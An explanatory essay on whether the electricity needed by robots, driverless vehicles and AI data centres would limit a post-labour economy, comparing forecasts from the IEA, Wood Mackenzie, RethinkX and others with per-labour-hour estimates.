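# Energy demand of robots and AI at scale, and whether it limits a post-labour economy

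## The question and the units needed to answer it

In a post-labour economy, machines do most of the work and most people do not live by wages. Robots would do the physical work, and AI models running in data centres would do the mental work. The extreme case is full automation, in which machines can do every task that production needs, including making more machines. No country has a post-labour economy. Much of the writing about the idea concerns who would own the machines and how everyone else would get an income. Whether there would be enough energy to run such an economy is a separate, more physical question.

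Supporters expect a post-labour economy to be far larger than today's. *Life after work*, an essay from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs with AI, argues that machines could not take most people's jobs without huge gains in GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, because the old output would continue and machines could then multiply it. This is too strong as a general rule, since a machine only slightly cheaper than a worker can displace the worker and add little output. The reasoning holds up better for machines much cheaper than people. The economy's size matters here because a larger economy ordinarily uses more energy.

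David Shapiro, writing as daveshap, in *What do I mean when I say "Post-Labor Economics" anyways?*, prefers "post-labor" to "post-scarcity" because an end to all scarcity is physically impossible. Energy is an obvious candidate to stay scarce. A machine draws power for every hour it works, and the person it replaces still uses energy to eat, travel and heat a home. Fatih Birol, who heads the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and compiles much of the world's energy data, says in the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that "there is no AI without energy".

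In Mindplex's *Paul Cockshott on the Economics of Automation* (2023), the computer scientist and economist Paul Cockshott compared the power used by a supercomputer and by human brains. He estimated that Tesla's Dojo, which could perform a billion billion operations a second, matched about 100 brains. Dojo drew one to two megawatts (a megawatt is a thousand kilowatts), while 100 brains run on about 1.5 kilowatts, so the machine needed roughly a thousand times as much power. Cockshott concluded that AI would increase demand for electricity just as energy was growing scarce and expensive, and that an ever larger share of GDP would have to go into non-fossil supply. The hardware in his comparison is now old. He also compared raw operations, but employers care about finished tasks, and a computer can draft a contract without imitating every synapse in a brain. Even if the ratio were much smaller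 than a thousand, though, energy could still limit a post-labour economy, because machines would be doing most of the world's work.

### Two opposing views

The philosopher Rupert Read, in *The Rise of the Robot*, expects mass robotisation to be temporary. He argues that within a generation or two, planetary limits and pollution crises will restrict the raw materials and energy that robots depend on. He calls the turning point "Peak Robot" and guesses that it will come within about 20 years if things go well and within about 50 if they go badly. It comes earlier in the good case because people choose to consume less before collapsing ecosystems force them to.

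Enthusiasts tell Read that robots, which need neither sleep nor holidays, would use resources more efficiently than workers do. He replies that this saves resources only if the workers disappear. If the same people go on eating and taking holidays, the robots' consumption is added to theirs. He is right, apart from some savings on commuting and office heating. But the added demand becomes a limit only if supply cannot grow to meet it, and Read gives no energy figures on that point, relying instead on the general case for limits to growth.

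RethinkX's *How much electricity would a billion robots require* (2026) takes the opposite position. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, accepts that a billion humanoid robots would need a lot of electricity, 11 to 12% of what the world now generates, but denies that this sets a limit. It argues that countries can invest in power alongside robots, much as they are already adding supply for data centres, electric cars and air conditioning. Solar output has been doubling roughly every three years. Robots could help make and install the panels, and cheap power would make robots cheaper to run.

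RethinkX's figure covers only the energy the robots themselves use. Its argument also assumes that the fleet arrives over a decade or two while solar power keeps growing quickly. If robots came much faster, or solar growth slowed, the argument would be less reassuring.

Both sides expect robots to add to energy demand, but they disagree about supply. Read treats usable energy as limited and shrinking, while RethinkX treats it as a factory product whose quantity depends on how many factories there are. Settling the disagreement requires numbers in units that people often mix up.

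### Power, energy and capacity factor

Power is the rate at which energy is used, just as speed is the rate at which distance is covered. Power is measured in watts, and a kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts. Anything that draws one kilowatt for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy. *Measuring electricity*, a primer from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours, or 0.2 kWh, in five hours.

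A labourer produces 75 watts of power through the working day, according to BuildingGreen. Over eight hours, that is 0.6 kWh, less than the 1 kWh a 100-watt bulb uses in ten hours. This gives some idea of how much physical work a kilowatt-hour represents, but not of how much energy a robot would use, because few employers pay for raw mechanical effort.

The terawatt-hour (TWh), a billion kilowatt-hours, is a convenient unit for the energy use of whole countries and industries. A US home draws about one kilowatt on average over a year, according to Lehigh University's *Measuring Electricity*. A year has 8,760 hours, so one terawatt-hour would supply about 114,000 homes for a year.

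| Unit | What it measures | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilowatt (kW) | Power | 1,000 watts | Average draw of one US home |
| Gigawatt (GW) | Power | 1 million kW | Average draw of a million US homes |
| Kilowatt-hour (kWh) | Energy | 1 kW for one hour | A 100-watt bulb lit for ten hours |
| Terawatt-hour (TWh) | Energy | 1 billion kWh | A year's electricity for about 114,000 US homes |

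Developers usually describe a power station by its maximum output, in gigawatts, but no station runs at its maximum all year. A station's capacity factor is its average output as a share of that maximum. One gigawatt running all year yields 8.76 TWh. A one-gigawatt nuclear plant with a capacity factor of 90% therefore yields 7.9 TWh a year, and a one-gigawatt solar farm with a capacity factor of 20% yields 1.75 TWh. Matching the nuclear plant's annual output would take 4.5 GW of solar, so announcements that compare the two only in gigawatts make the solar farm's output look much larger than it is. Likewise, a data centre with a one-gigawatt connection uses 8.76 TWh a year only if it draws the full gigawatt day and night.

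Yearly totals also don't show when electricity is used. In South Australia and California, wholesale electricity prices were below zero for around a fifth of hours in the first half of 2026, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). During the European heatwaves that June, the gap between midday and evening prices reached $600 per megawatt-hour in several markets. A robot that can charge at noon and a computer that must run at eight in the evening may use the same kilowatt-hours but need quite different supplies. The computer needs firm power, meaning electricity that is available on demand in any weather.

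### How much electricity the world uses

The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, 3% more than in 2024. The IEA expects consumption to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, reaching 30,700 TWh. The 2025 total is equivalent to an average of about 3,300 gigawatts, or about 400 watts per person.

Any estimate of the electricity machines would need can be compared with total world consumption and its yearly growth. One per cent of the total is 286 TWh, and the IEA forecasts growth of about 1,050 TWh a year. A new demand of 1,000 TWh would therefore be only 3.5% of present consumption, but nearly as much as a full year's growth from all other causes. Spread over twenty years, it would add only 50 TWh a year, about 5% of the forecast growth. If it arrived in a single year, it would nearly double the rate at which the world has to add supply.

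Published totals differ slightly. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, an earlier report, gives 28,200 TWh for 2025 and forecasts 33,600 TWh for 2030; the agency has since revised its 2025 data. RethinkX's world figure of 31,700 TWh is for generation, which exceeds consumption because power stations use some of their output and power lines lose some. A given demand is about a tenth smaller as a share of generation than as a share of consumption.

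Electricity use per person varies widely around the average of 400 watts. Das (2026), in *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035*, reports yearly use of about 200 kWh per person in sub-Saharan Africa and around 7,000 kWh in advanced economies and China. Some 730 million people have no electricity at all. There is already demand for much of the growth in supply, whether or not robots arrive. World electricity use may nearly double by 2050, according to an IEA projection cited in Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*.

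Electricity is also only part of the energy the world uses. Most cars burn petrol, most ships burn oil, and many furnaces burn coal or gas. Electricity made up 21% of the energy that reached final users in 2025, and the IEA expects 24% in 2030. (A later IEA study, which Das covers, puts the present share at 23%.) Electricity is a smaller share of all the energy the world extracts and harvests. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) puts total energy consumption in 2025 at 655 exajoules. An exajoule is about 278 TWh, so the total is some 182,000 TWh, and electricity's 28,600 TWh is just under 16% of it. This share is below 21% largely because the total includes the heat that power stations lose in turning fuel into electricity.

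The distinction between electricity and total energy matters for automation because machines can replace fuel use with electricity use. An electric robot excavator that replaces a diesel one adds to electricity use but may still reduce total energy use, since electric motors waste much less energy than engines do. A forecast of how much robots will raise electricity demand is therefore not enough to predict the change in total energy use. Because of such differences in waste, many analysts prefer to count "useful energy", the motion, heat and light that people get after losses. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reported that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* put a strong focus on this measure for the first time.

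### Four meanings of "constraint"

People who call energy a constraint on automation can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

They may mean a ceiling on how much automation is possible, beyond which no more energy could be had at any price or after any wait. Read's essay makes a claim of this kind. Testing it requires estimates of the energy a machine uses to replace a labour-hour (one hour of human work) and of the most energy that sunlight, wind, uranium and other sources could ever supply. A shortage of transformers this year is irrelevant to this claim.

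That shortage would count as evidence for a limit on speed. Under such a limit, the energy exists, but power stations, cables and factories take years to build. Anyone who looks only ten years ahead can easily mistake this for a ceiling. The relevant evidence is construction times, order books and past rates of growth. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA judges that bottlenecks have already made the fastest near-term scenarios for data centres less likely, despite booming investment. It adds that money now going into relieving those bottlenecks could raise demand after 2030. RethinkX's position is compatible with a speed limit, because investment takes time.

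Energy could also be so expensive that human work is cheaper than machine work. If the electricity and hardware needed to replace an hour of labour cost more than the wage, an employer will keep the worker even if energy is plentiful. Cockshott's warning about scarce and expensive energy is mostly about this limit. Testing it means comparing the cost of machine work with wages in each job and country, and working out how both would change as machines spread. Energy price shocks also affect countries differently. When the loss of gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz drove up fuel costs in 2026, Bangladesh and Pakistan cut their electricity use, while the IEA found average US wholesale prices in the second quarter largely unchanged from a year before.

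Climate policy could also limit energy use, because governments may tax or forbid energy that is physically available and cheap, especially coal. Evans reports that the IEA has the world on course for at least 2.4C of warming this century. A return to 1.5C by 2100 remains possible in the IEA's scenarios, but only after decades of overshoot in which warming would reach 1.7C. Assessing this limit requires the emissions from the energy supply the machines would actually use. It also requires a judgement about whether governments would enforce the limit when it became expensive, since they can repeal a carbon law but not a physical limit. Read doesn't separate the climate limit from the physical one, but one could accept his climate argument and still reject the claim that energy will run short.

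All four tests depend on how large the demand would be. That demand has four parts: electricity to move the machines, electricity for their computing, energy to build them, and energy to supply the larger economy they would make possible.

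## Electricity used by robot bodies and driverless vehicles

A fleet's yearly electricity use is the number of machines, times the average power each one draws, times the hours each one runs. A thousand robots that draw half a kilowatt for 4,000 hours a year use 2 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.002 TWh. Forecasters rarely publish all three numbers, and two estimates for the same number of robots can differ threefold because one assumes an eight-hour day and the other assumes they work around the clock. For a post-labour economy, electricity per labour-hour is a more useful figure, because a given amount of work can come from many robots working short days or fewer working long ones.

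A robot's body includes its motors, sensors and onboard computer. Many robots will also rely on computing in distant data centres, but the electricity for that computing counts as electricity used by AI.

### Industrial robots

Factories already run millions of robots, mostly fixed arms that weld, paint or move parts. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, estimated in August 2026 that 5 million industrial robots use 78 TWh a year, or 0.3% of the world's electricity. It forecast that robots of all kinds will use 363 TWh in 2035, including 357 TWh for 16 million industrial robots and 6 TWh for humanoids.

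Dividing total electricity use by the number of industrial robots gives about 15,600 kWh a year per robot today, an average of 1.8 kW day and night. The figure for 2035 is 22,300 kWh, or 43% more. Wood Mackenzie's announcement doesn't explain the increase. Factories might run their robots for longer, buy bigger ones or add computing to them, while better motors would reduce electricity use. In *Rise of the robots*, the firm's Liew lists the efficiency of future robots, the pace of adoption and the location of new factories among the factors that will determine demand. At today's use per robot, 16 million robots would need 250 TWh a year, so the increase per robot accounts for 30% of the industrial forecast.

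The fleet size also looks high. To grow from 5 million to 16 million robots in ten years, the fleet must expand by 12% a year, adding 600,000 in the first year. But Wood Mackenzie puts annual installations at 500,000 in 2025 and expects them to pass 1 million by 2032. If installations rose steadily at that pace until 2035, factories would install about 9 million robots, and the fleet would reach 14 million even if none were scrapped. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) also reports that annual installations have stayed roughly level in recent years, at 550,000 in 2024, despite a surge of investment in robotics. Wood Mackenzie calls the 363 TWh total its "base case" but places the industrial part in the "upper range", which is the more fitting label.

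Even the upper range is small next to world demand. It would add 285 TWh over ten years, an average of 28.5 TWh a year, which is less than 3% of the yearly growth in consumption that the IEA expects from all causes. These totals don't show that power constraints are "becoming a real brake on robotic adoption", as Liew says in the announcement. A local shortage is more plausible because, by Wood Mackenzie's count, China takes over 70% of new industrial robots, and they usually draw power directly from the local grid.

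### What a humanoid robot draws

Humanoid robots have arms and usually legs so they can work in buildings and with tools made for people. Few have done paid work for long, and the best evidence on their electricity use comes from laboratories.

Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026), in *Stay Seated*, measured the power that a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid that many laboratories use, drew from its battery. It drew 111 watts standing still and 101 watts sitting on an office chair. They ran only one 60-second trial in each posture, so the difference is uncertain. At 111 watts, the robot's 421 watt-hour battery would last 3.8 hours.

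Standing uses power because a motor needs current to produce the torque (turning force) that holds a bent knee in place, and this current heats the motor's windings even though nothing moves. The chair took much of this load off the motors but saved only 10 watts. Most of the other 100 watts probably went to the computer, sensors and other electronics, although Yanagida and colleagues did not measure these separately.

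Movement adds to this standing load. In *X2-N*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid that weighs 30.7 kg, stands 1.3 metres tall and can turn its feet into wheels. Standing still, it drew 74 watts to hold itself up and run its onboard computer, communications and motor electronics. Walking took 128 to 173 watts, depending on speed. Rolling took 94 to 111 watts with straight knees, and bending them added 12 to 18 watts. At the slowest rolling speed, the standing load made up almost 80% of the total, so a more efficient motor would have saved little.

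Lifting is harder to summarise because the losses vary from joint to joint. In *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, Deniz, Vega and Parsons (2026) fitted a model to power measurements from the robot's left arm. Friction caused the largest losses in most joints, but heating in the motor windings dominated at the elbow and at the shoulder joint that twists the arm. This heating rises with the square of the current, which is roughly proportional to torque, so doubling the load on a joint roughly quadruples the heating. A robot that carries crates all day will therefore use much more electricity than one that folds shirts.

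Software can reduce the energy a robot uses to walk. *ECO* (2026) trained a small humanoid called BRUCE to walk under an explicit limit on energy use, and its motors drew about 2.5 watts. A standard reinforcement-learning controller used 2.3 times as much at a similar speed, and a controller that plans its steps from a physical model used about six times as much. The saving applies only to the motors, so the whole robot's energy use would fall by a smaller proportion.

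A robot's peak power can be much higher than these averages. Ning and colleagues recorded a peak of 1,019 watts during a slow walk that averaged 133 watts. According to *ToddlerBot* (2025), a paper on a miniature humanoid, power supplies for full-scale humanoids often exceed 2 kW. A supply has to cover the peaks, so multiplying its rating by the hours in a year would overstate consumption several times over.

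The battery measurements leave out energy lost in charging. If the charger and battery together lose 15%, the fastest walk requires 204 watts from the socket to supply 173 from the battery. A larger, 70 kg robot would draw about 300 watts from the battery and 350 from the socket if it had the same standing load as Ning's and the rest of its walking power rose in proportion to its weight. This is a rough estimate. Heavy lifting or a more powerful computer would raise it, while wheels or long spells at a workbench would lower it.

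The IEA's chapter on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines such as robots and vehicles, focuses more on batteries and gives no estimate of how much electricity robots use. Some multi-purpose robots run for only one or two hours on a charge. The agency calculates that batteries would need to store about twice as much energy per kilogram for robots to match a human shift, which would take around ten years at the present rate of improvement. However, doubling would give eight hours only to a robot that already runs for four, so those that run for one or two would still fall short. Swapping batteries is quicker, but it adds cost and suits only some workplaces.

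Short battery life means an employer needs more robots to cover a shift. It has little effect on the electricity used per hour of work, because a robot waiting at a charger uses little power for movement.

### A billion humanoids

Wood Mackenzie estimates that the electricity to run a G1 for eight hours a day costs US$82 a year, at US$0.14 per kilowatt-hour. That works out at 586 kWh a year, or an average of 0.2 kW while running, which is close to the power measured for a robot of this size walking briskly. A billion such robots would use about 590 TWh a year. Wood Mackenzie says a fleet of a billion by 2050 could use as much electricity in a year as South Korea generates in 2026.

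RethinkX's estimate for a billion robots, about 3,650 TWh, is six times higher. RethinkX assumes 10 kWh per robot per day as a midpoint, and acknowledges that a robot doing heavy labour will use more and an idle one far less. A still higher estimate is based on every robot drawing one kilowatt continuously.

| Estimate | Use per robot per day | A billion robots for a year | Electricity per hour of running |
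|---|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie | 1.6 kWh (0.2 kW for 8 hours) | 590 TWh | 0.2 kWh |
| RethinkX | 10 kWh (hours not stated) | 3,650 TWh | 0.4 kWh if it runs 24 hours, 1.25 kWh if it runs 8 |
| One kilowatt, nonstop | 24 kWh | 8,760 TWh | 1 kWh |

The highest total is 15 times the lowest, much of it because robots that never stop work three times as many hours as robots on an eight-hour day. Energy use per hour of running differs fivefold, which reflects uncertainty about how large and how busy the robots will be. One kilowatt looks too high as an average for today's small humanoids, since it would empty a G1's battery in 25 minutes. It is more plausible for a large machine that spends its day lifting.

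Replacing all human work with robots would take an estimated 1,400 to 7,000 TWh of electricity a year, or 5 to 24% of what the world used in 2025. This assumes that 3.5 billion people each work 2,000 hours a year, a total of 7 trillion labour-hours, and that robots use 0.2 to 1 kWh for each of those hours. At the rough figure of 350 watts for an adult-sized robot, the total would be 2,450 TWh, or about 9%.

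This calculation assumes that a robot works as fast as a person. A robot that takes twice as long over each task uses twice the electricity per labour-hour, and early robots may well be slow. But much human work is done at desks and needs no robot body, and many physical jobs will go to specialised machines. A factory arm that averages 1.8 kW could still use less electricity per labour-hour than a humanoid if it did the work of ten people.

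At the pace of growth the IEA forecasts for 2026 and 2027, world electricity consumption would rise by 7,000 TWh in less than seven years. Electricity for robot bodies is therefore very unlikely to limit how far automation can go. Whether it could slow automation depends on how quickly robots come into use.

### How fast the fleet could grow

Forecasts of humanoid robot numbers differ widely. Wood Mackenzie expects more than 10 million humanoids to be in use by 2035, with over 4 million shipped that year. Interact Analysis, a market research firm, expects shipments of just over 700,000 in 2035, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026). Interact Analysis puts current shipments below 100,000 a year and expects the commercial turning point in 2032.

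Price does not seem to explain the difference. Interact Analysis forecasts revenue of about US$15 billion in 2035, which implies about US$21,000 per robot. The IEA reports that humanoids for industrial use now cost at least US$100,000. Interact Analysis therefore expects modest sales even after a steep fall in price, which it attributes to immature AI, scarce training data and hardware that wears out too soon. Only about 10% of the humanoids produced in 2025 were put to practical work. Most of the others were used for research, entertainment or collecting training data, so counting robots overstates how much labour they replace.

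The lower forecast better describes what robots can do now, though AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected and could remove some of these obstacles early. Interact Analysis also expects industry to prefer wheeled robots in the near term, which would use less electricity than walking robots, based on measurements by Ning and colleagues.

The disagreement hardly matters for the grid before 2035, but it could afterwards. Ten million humanoids using 6 TWh would account for about 0.02% of the world's present consumption. The fleet would have to grow by 36% a year to get from 10 million robots in 2035 to a billion in 2050, and about 260 million of those robots would be added in the final year. Those additions would use 155 TWh at Wood Mackenzie's rate of use and 960 TWh at RethinkX's, which is nearly as much as the IEA's forecast for a year's growth in demand from all causes.

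### Driverless vehicles

If people travel the same distance in the same kind of vehicle, automation adds only the electricity used by the computer and sensors. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, says that its system operates entirely onboard because it has to make decisions in real time. The car's battery or fuel therefore supplies the electricity for this computing, so data centre figures do not include it.

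Early driverless systems used a lot of power. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported that one Nvidia driving computer used 500 watts, and that the total was more than 1,000 watts with sensors, antennas and other equipment. A duplicate system for safety would have brought the total to almost 2,000 watts.

*Data Centers on Wheels* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2022) estimated the emissions such loads would cause across a worldwide fleet. It multiplied the number of vehicles by the computer's power, the hours driven and the emissions from each kilowatt-hour. The computers in a billion cars, each drawing 0.84 kW for an hour a day, would cause as many emissions as all the world's data centres did in 2018. They would use 307 TWh of electricity a year. Data centres have grown a great deal since, to 485 TWh in 2025, so the comparison is less alarming than it was in 2022.

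The same study found that the computing a driving chip could do per watt was doubling every 2.8 years. If workloads doubled every three years and electricity became cleaner only at its 2019 pace, chips would have to double their efficiency every 1.1 years to keep emissions from onboard computing in 2050 at the level of data-centre emissions in 2018. Sudhakar and colleagues left out the sensors, so their estimates were low in that respect.

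Power use has since settled at around one kilowatt. InsideEVs reports that Waymo's Jaguar taxis use about 1 kW for self-driving, including 29 cameras and five lidar units, which measure distance with lasers. The carmaker Rivian is aiming for roughly 1.1 kW, or 22 kWh over a 20-hour taxi shift. Chips have become more efficient, so developers have probably used much of the gain for heavier computing.

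If the computers and sensors in each driverless car drew 1 kW, a billion cars driving an hour a day would use 365 TWh a year to power them, or 1.3% of the world's present electricity consumption. Sudhakar and colleagues pointed out that 100 million shared cars driving ten hours a day would use the same amount. Driverless private cars replace no paid work, but a driverless taxi or lorry uses about 1 kWh for computing and sensing for each hour of a driver's work it replaces, which is at the upper end of the range for humanoids.

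However, people may not keep driving the same distance. Sudhakar and colleagues collected projections ranging from 35% less driving, if people share cars, to 40% more, if passengers can work on the way and people who cannot drive gain access to cars. An electric car that uses 0.2 kWh per kilometre draws 8 kW to move at 40 kilometres an hour, compared with 1 kW for its self-driving system. With 40% more driving, cars would use an extra 3.2 kWh for movement and 1.4 kWh for self-driving for each hour that people drive today. With 35% less, they would save 2.8 kWh on movement and use 0.65 kWh for self-driving, so their total electricity use would fall.

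## Electricity used by AI in place of human mental work

Most AI that replaces office work will run in data centres, buildings full of servers that also handle streaming, banking and email. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.7% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for only part of that. The IEA expects data centres built around AI chips to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. This implies they used about 150 TWh in 2025, or half a per cent of world consumption.

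### What the forecasts for 2030 measure

The IEA's central projection is that data centres of all kinds will use 945 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency also publishes three other scenarios.

| IEA case | Main assumption | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Central projection | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, and shortages ease | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
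| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI, leaner models and hardware | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption and less investment | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

The IEA's highest and lowest cases differ by only 175 TWh in 2030, when bottlenecks still limit growth in the highest case, but by almost 700 TWh in 2035. The IEA calls its 2035 numbers exploratory.

These projections date from April 2026. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* came out in November, and Evans reports that its main scenarios changed little from the year before, despite the Hormuz crisis. That makes a drastic revision of the projections less likely, but data centres use so little of the world's energy that even a large change to their share could go unnoticed in the totals.

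The IEA projects demand from the number of servers that manufacturers have shipped and expect to ship, and its estimate of the average power each type draws. A server draws some power even when idle, and more as it gets busier. For example, one that draws 2 kW idle and 10 kW at full load averages 6 kW if it is busy half the time. The IEA then adds electricity for cooling and other overheads, which equalled 38% of the computing equipment's own use in 2025 and should fall to 29% by 2030. In the central case, yearly shipments of AI chips rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, when the industry adds about 20 GW of AI servers a year.

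This is a sensible way to forecast electricity use in 2030, because only servers that get built will use electricity. It can't show how much electricity full automation would need, though, because the calculation doesn't include the amount of work to be done. The forecast also already reflects supply limits, so a shortage of memory chips lowers it even if employers want far more AI than they can get. A low forecast is therefore not evidence that automation needs only a modest amount of power.

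Present chatbot use is also a poor guide to AI's future electricity demand. The IEA calculates that ten billion AI queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year, even at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour (Wh) each. That is less than 1% of what data centres use now. AI companies are each planning tens of gigawatts of new capacity, most of which must be for something other than short text answers. None of the companies that disclose energy per query has said how it will divide that capacity between training new models, generating video and running agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with many steps).

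### From a day's work to kilowatt-hours

Another approach is to start with the work and calculate the electricity it would take. AI companies publish their prices but rarely their electricity use. A model from 2026 therefore calculates what an employer would pay for a day of AI work, and then how much of that money is spent on power. It covers only inference, the running of a trained model, which the IEA says now uses more energy than training.

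The calculation begins with tokens, the small pieces of text or data that AI models read and write. Providers charge by the token.

| Step | Middle value | Result for an eight-hour workday |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to do the work | 12 million | 12 million tokens |
| Price of tokens | $1.40 per million | $16.80 |
| Share of the price that goes on delivering the service | 60% | $10.08 |
| Electricity's share of delivery costs | 12% | $1.21 |
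| Price of electricity | $0.06 per kWh | 20 kWh |

The price per million tokens is lower than most advertised prices for leading models because an agent rereads its instructions and earlier work at every step, and providers charge much less for material their servers have already stored. The 60% comes from company accounts. In the first half of 2025, for example, OpenAI spent $2.5 billion on delivering its services, or 58% of the $4.3 billion they earned. The price of electricity is roughly what large customers pay in Texas.

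Twenty kilowatt-hours per eight-hour working day is 2.5 kWh per labour-hour. At that rate, AI doing the work of a billion people for 250 days a year would use 5,000 TWh. For all 3.5 billion workers, it would use about 17,500 TWh, or 61% of present world electricity consumption. The model's simulation, which varies all the inputs, gives about 20,000 TWh for the whole workforce.

The reliability of these totals depends mainly on the number in the first row, which has already needed a large revision. The first version of the model assumed about 140 million tokens a day at $5 per million. A reader then pointed the author to examples from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did analysts' work such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. The reader roughly estimated that eight hours of this work took 7 to 30 million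 tokens and cost $7 to $30. The author then cut the token estimate more than tenfold and the price by more than two-thirds.

Together these changes, prompted by a reader's comment, reduced the estimated electricity for a day's work about fortyfold. With the other inputs unchanged, the old numbers give 840 kWh for a day's work, and replacing the whole workforce would have taken 735,000 TWh a year, about 26 times the electricity the world now uses. Energy would have looked like a hard limit on automation.

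The new figure is better because it comes from real tasks, but there are only a few, and they are the kind AI does best, easy to divide into steps and easy to check. Work that is harder to divide or check may take more tokens. In tests by METR, an independent evaluator, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seemed to need tens of millions of tokens for tasks that take people only a few hours. Those tests also required the model to succeed only half the time. An employer who has to throw away every second attempt uses twice the electricity for each usable piece of work. Better models, however, may need fewer attempts and fewer tokens. The estimated range is half a million to 70 million tokens a day, which would mean between about 700 and 100,000 TWh for the whole workforce even if every other input were exactly right.

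The model's last two steps also use different electricity prices. Part of the evidence for electricity's 12% share is a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $35 billion to build and spends $1.3 billion a year on power. If it runs at full power all year, its power costs about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the model converts dollars into kilowatt-hours at 6 cents. At that price, the data centre's power would cost only about $530 million a year. If the building and its chips last three to five years, electricity would then make up 4 to 7% of its costs, instead of 10 to 16%. A 6% share would halve the model's result to 10 kWh a day, or about 1.3 kWh per labour-hour, and reduce the total for the whole workforce to 8,800 TWh.

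### From the brain to kilowatt-hours

The electricity AI needs to do human mental work can also be estimated without prices, from how much computing a human brain does and how much electricity a modern server needs to do the same amount. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that one petaflop per second (PFLOP/s), or a million billion calculations a second, would probably be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. The plausible range is from 0.01 to 100 PFLOP/s.

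A current server with eight AI chips can perform about 30 PFLOP/s at the low precision common in AI and draws about 12 kW, or 0.4 kW per PFLOP/s. At one PFLOP/s per worker, replacing an hour of labour takes 0.4 kWh. Because the server can run day and night while a person works about 2,000 hours a year, one server could replace more than a hundred workers. Replacing all 7 trillion hours that people work each year would take 2,800 TWh, or about 10% of present electricity consumption.

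Cockshott did an earlier version of this calculation, comparing Tesla's Dojo with human brains. It implied that a brain performs 10 PFLOP/s and that the machine needs roughly a thousand times as much power to match it. Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing is ten times lower, and with a current server the machine needs about 27 times as much power as the brain. Most of the difference between the two results comes from the lower estimate, and the rest from better chips.

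Carlsmith's range implies that replacing all human work would take anywhere from 28 TWh a year, a small fraction of what data centres already use, to 280,000 TWh, nearly ten times the world's annual electricity supply. The middle estimate leaves out cooling, which would add 10 to 30% in a modern data centre. It is also based on chips running at full speed, although in practice they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

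A deeper problem is that Carlsmith's estimate covers only hardware. A computer that matches the brain's computing power might still be unable to do its work, because the right software might not exist. Today's AI models were not designed to imitate a brain, and they can be far more efficient than one at some tasks and far less efficient at others.

### Why the two methods disagree

The token method gives 2.5 kWh per labour-hour, or 1.3 kWh with a consistent electricity price, while the brain-based method gives 0.4 kWh. The token figure is higher, as expected, because it reflects what AI agents use now, including electricity for rereading, checking, abandoned attempts and partly idle servers. The brain-based figure assumes a well-written program on a fully used chip.

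The two results don't conflict. On the same server, 2.5 kWh per labour-hour would power about 6 PFLOP/s of computing, which is well within Carlsmith's range. This agreement is weak support because the range is wide enough to include almost any answer.

The IEA gives indicative figures for the electricity that AI chips use, based on tests of openly available models. A medium-sized model used 0.05 Wh to answer a simple text query. With its reasoning mode on, in which it works through a problem at length before answering, it used 7.6 Wh. The IEA estimates that an agent built on this model would use about 50 Wh on a task that takes four to six calls to the model, each with reasoning.

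At that rate, 2.5 kWh would power 50 such tasks, or about 250 calls to the model, for every hour of human work. That many seems plausible for an agent that writes and tests software, but too high for one that answers customers' emails. If ten such tasks replaced an hour's work, the chips would use 0.5 kWh. These figures leave out cooling and the rest of the server, but commercial systems probably run their models more efficiently than the tests did. A typical office job could therefore fall near the lower end of the range, and more demanding jobs near the top.

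The IEA forecasts that AI data centres will use 465 TWh in 2030. If all of that electricity went to replacing human work at today's efficiency, AI could replace about 93 million full-time workers (under 3% of the world's workforce) at 2.5 kWh per labour-hour, or about 580 million (17%) at 0.4 kWh. Companies will also use the servers to train models and make videos, which should lower these numbers, but AI will use less energy per task by then, which should raise them.

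### Cheaper tasks and heavier tasks

Energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold annually in recent years, a rate the IEA calls unprecedented in energy history. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 Wh.

Leading AI chips have done 30 to 40% more computing per watt each year. Better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Multiplied together, these make just under a fourfold gain each year. Any gain beyond that has to come from how companies run their models, for example by handling many requests at once, storing text that a model has already processed, or sending easy questions to smaller models. Some of these savings can't be repeated, since a fully used server has no idle time left to fill. A tenfold gain every year for another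 decade therefore looks unlikely, but a fourfold gain would still be very fast.

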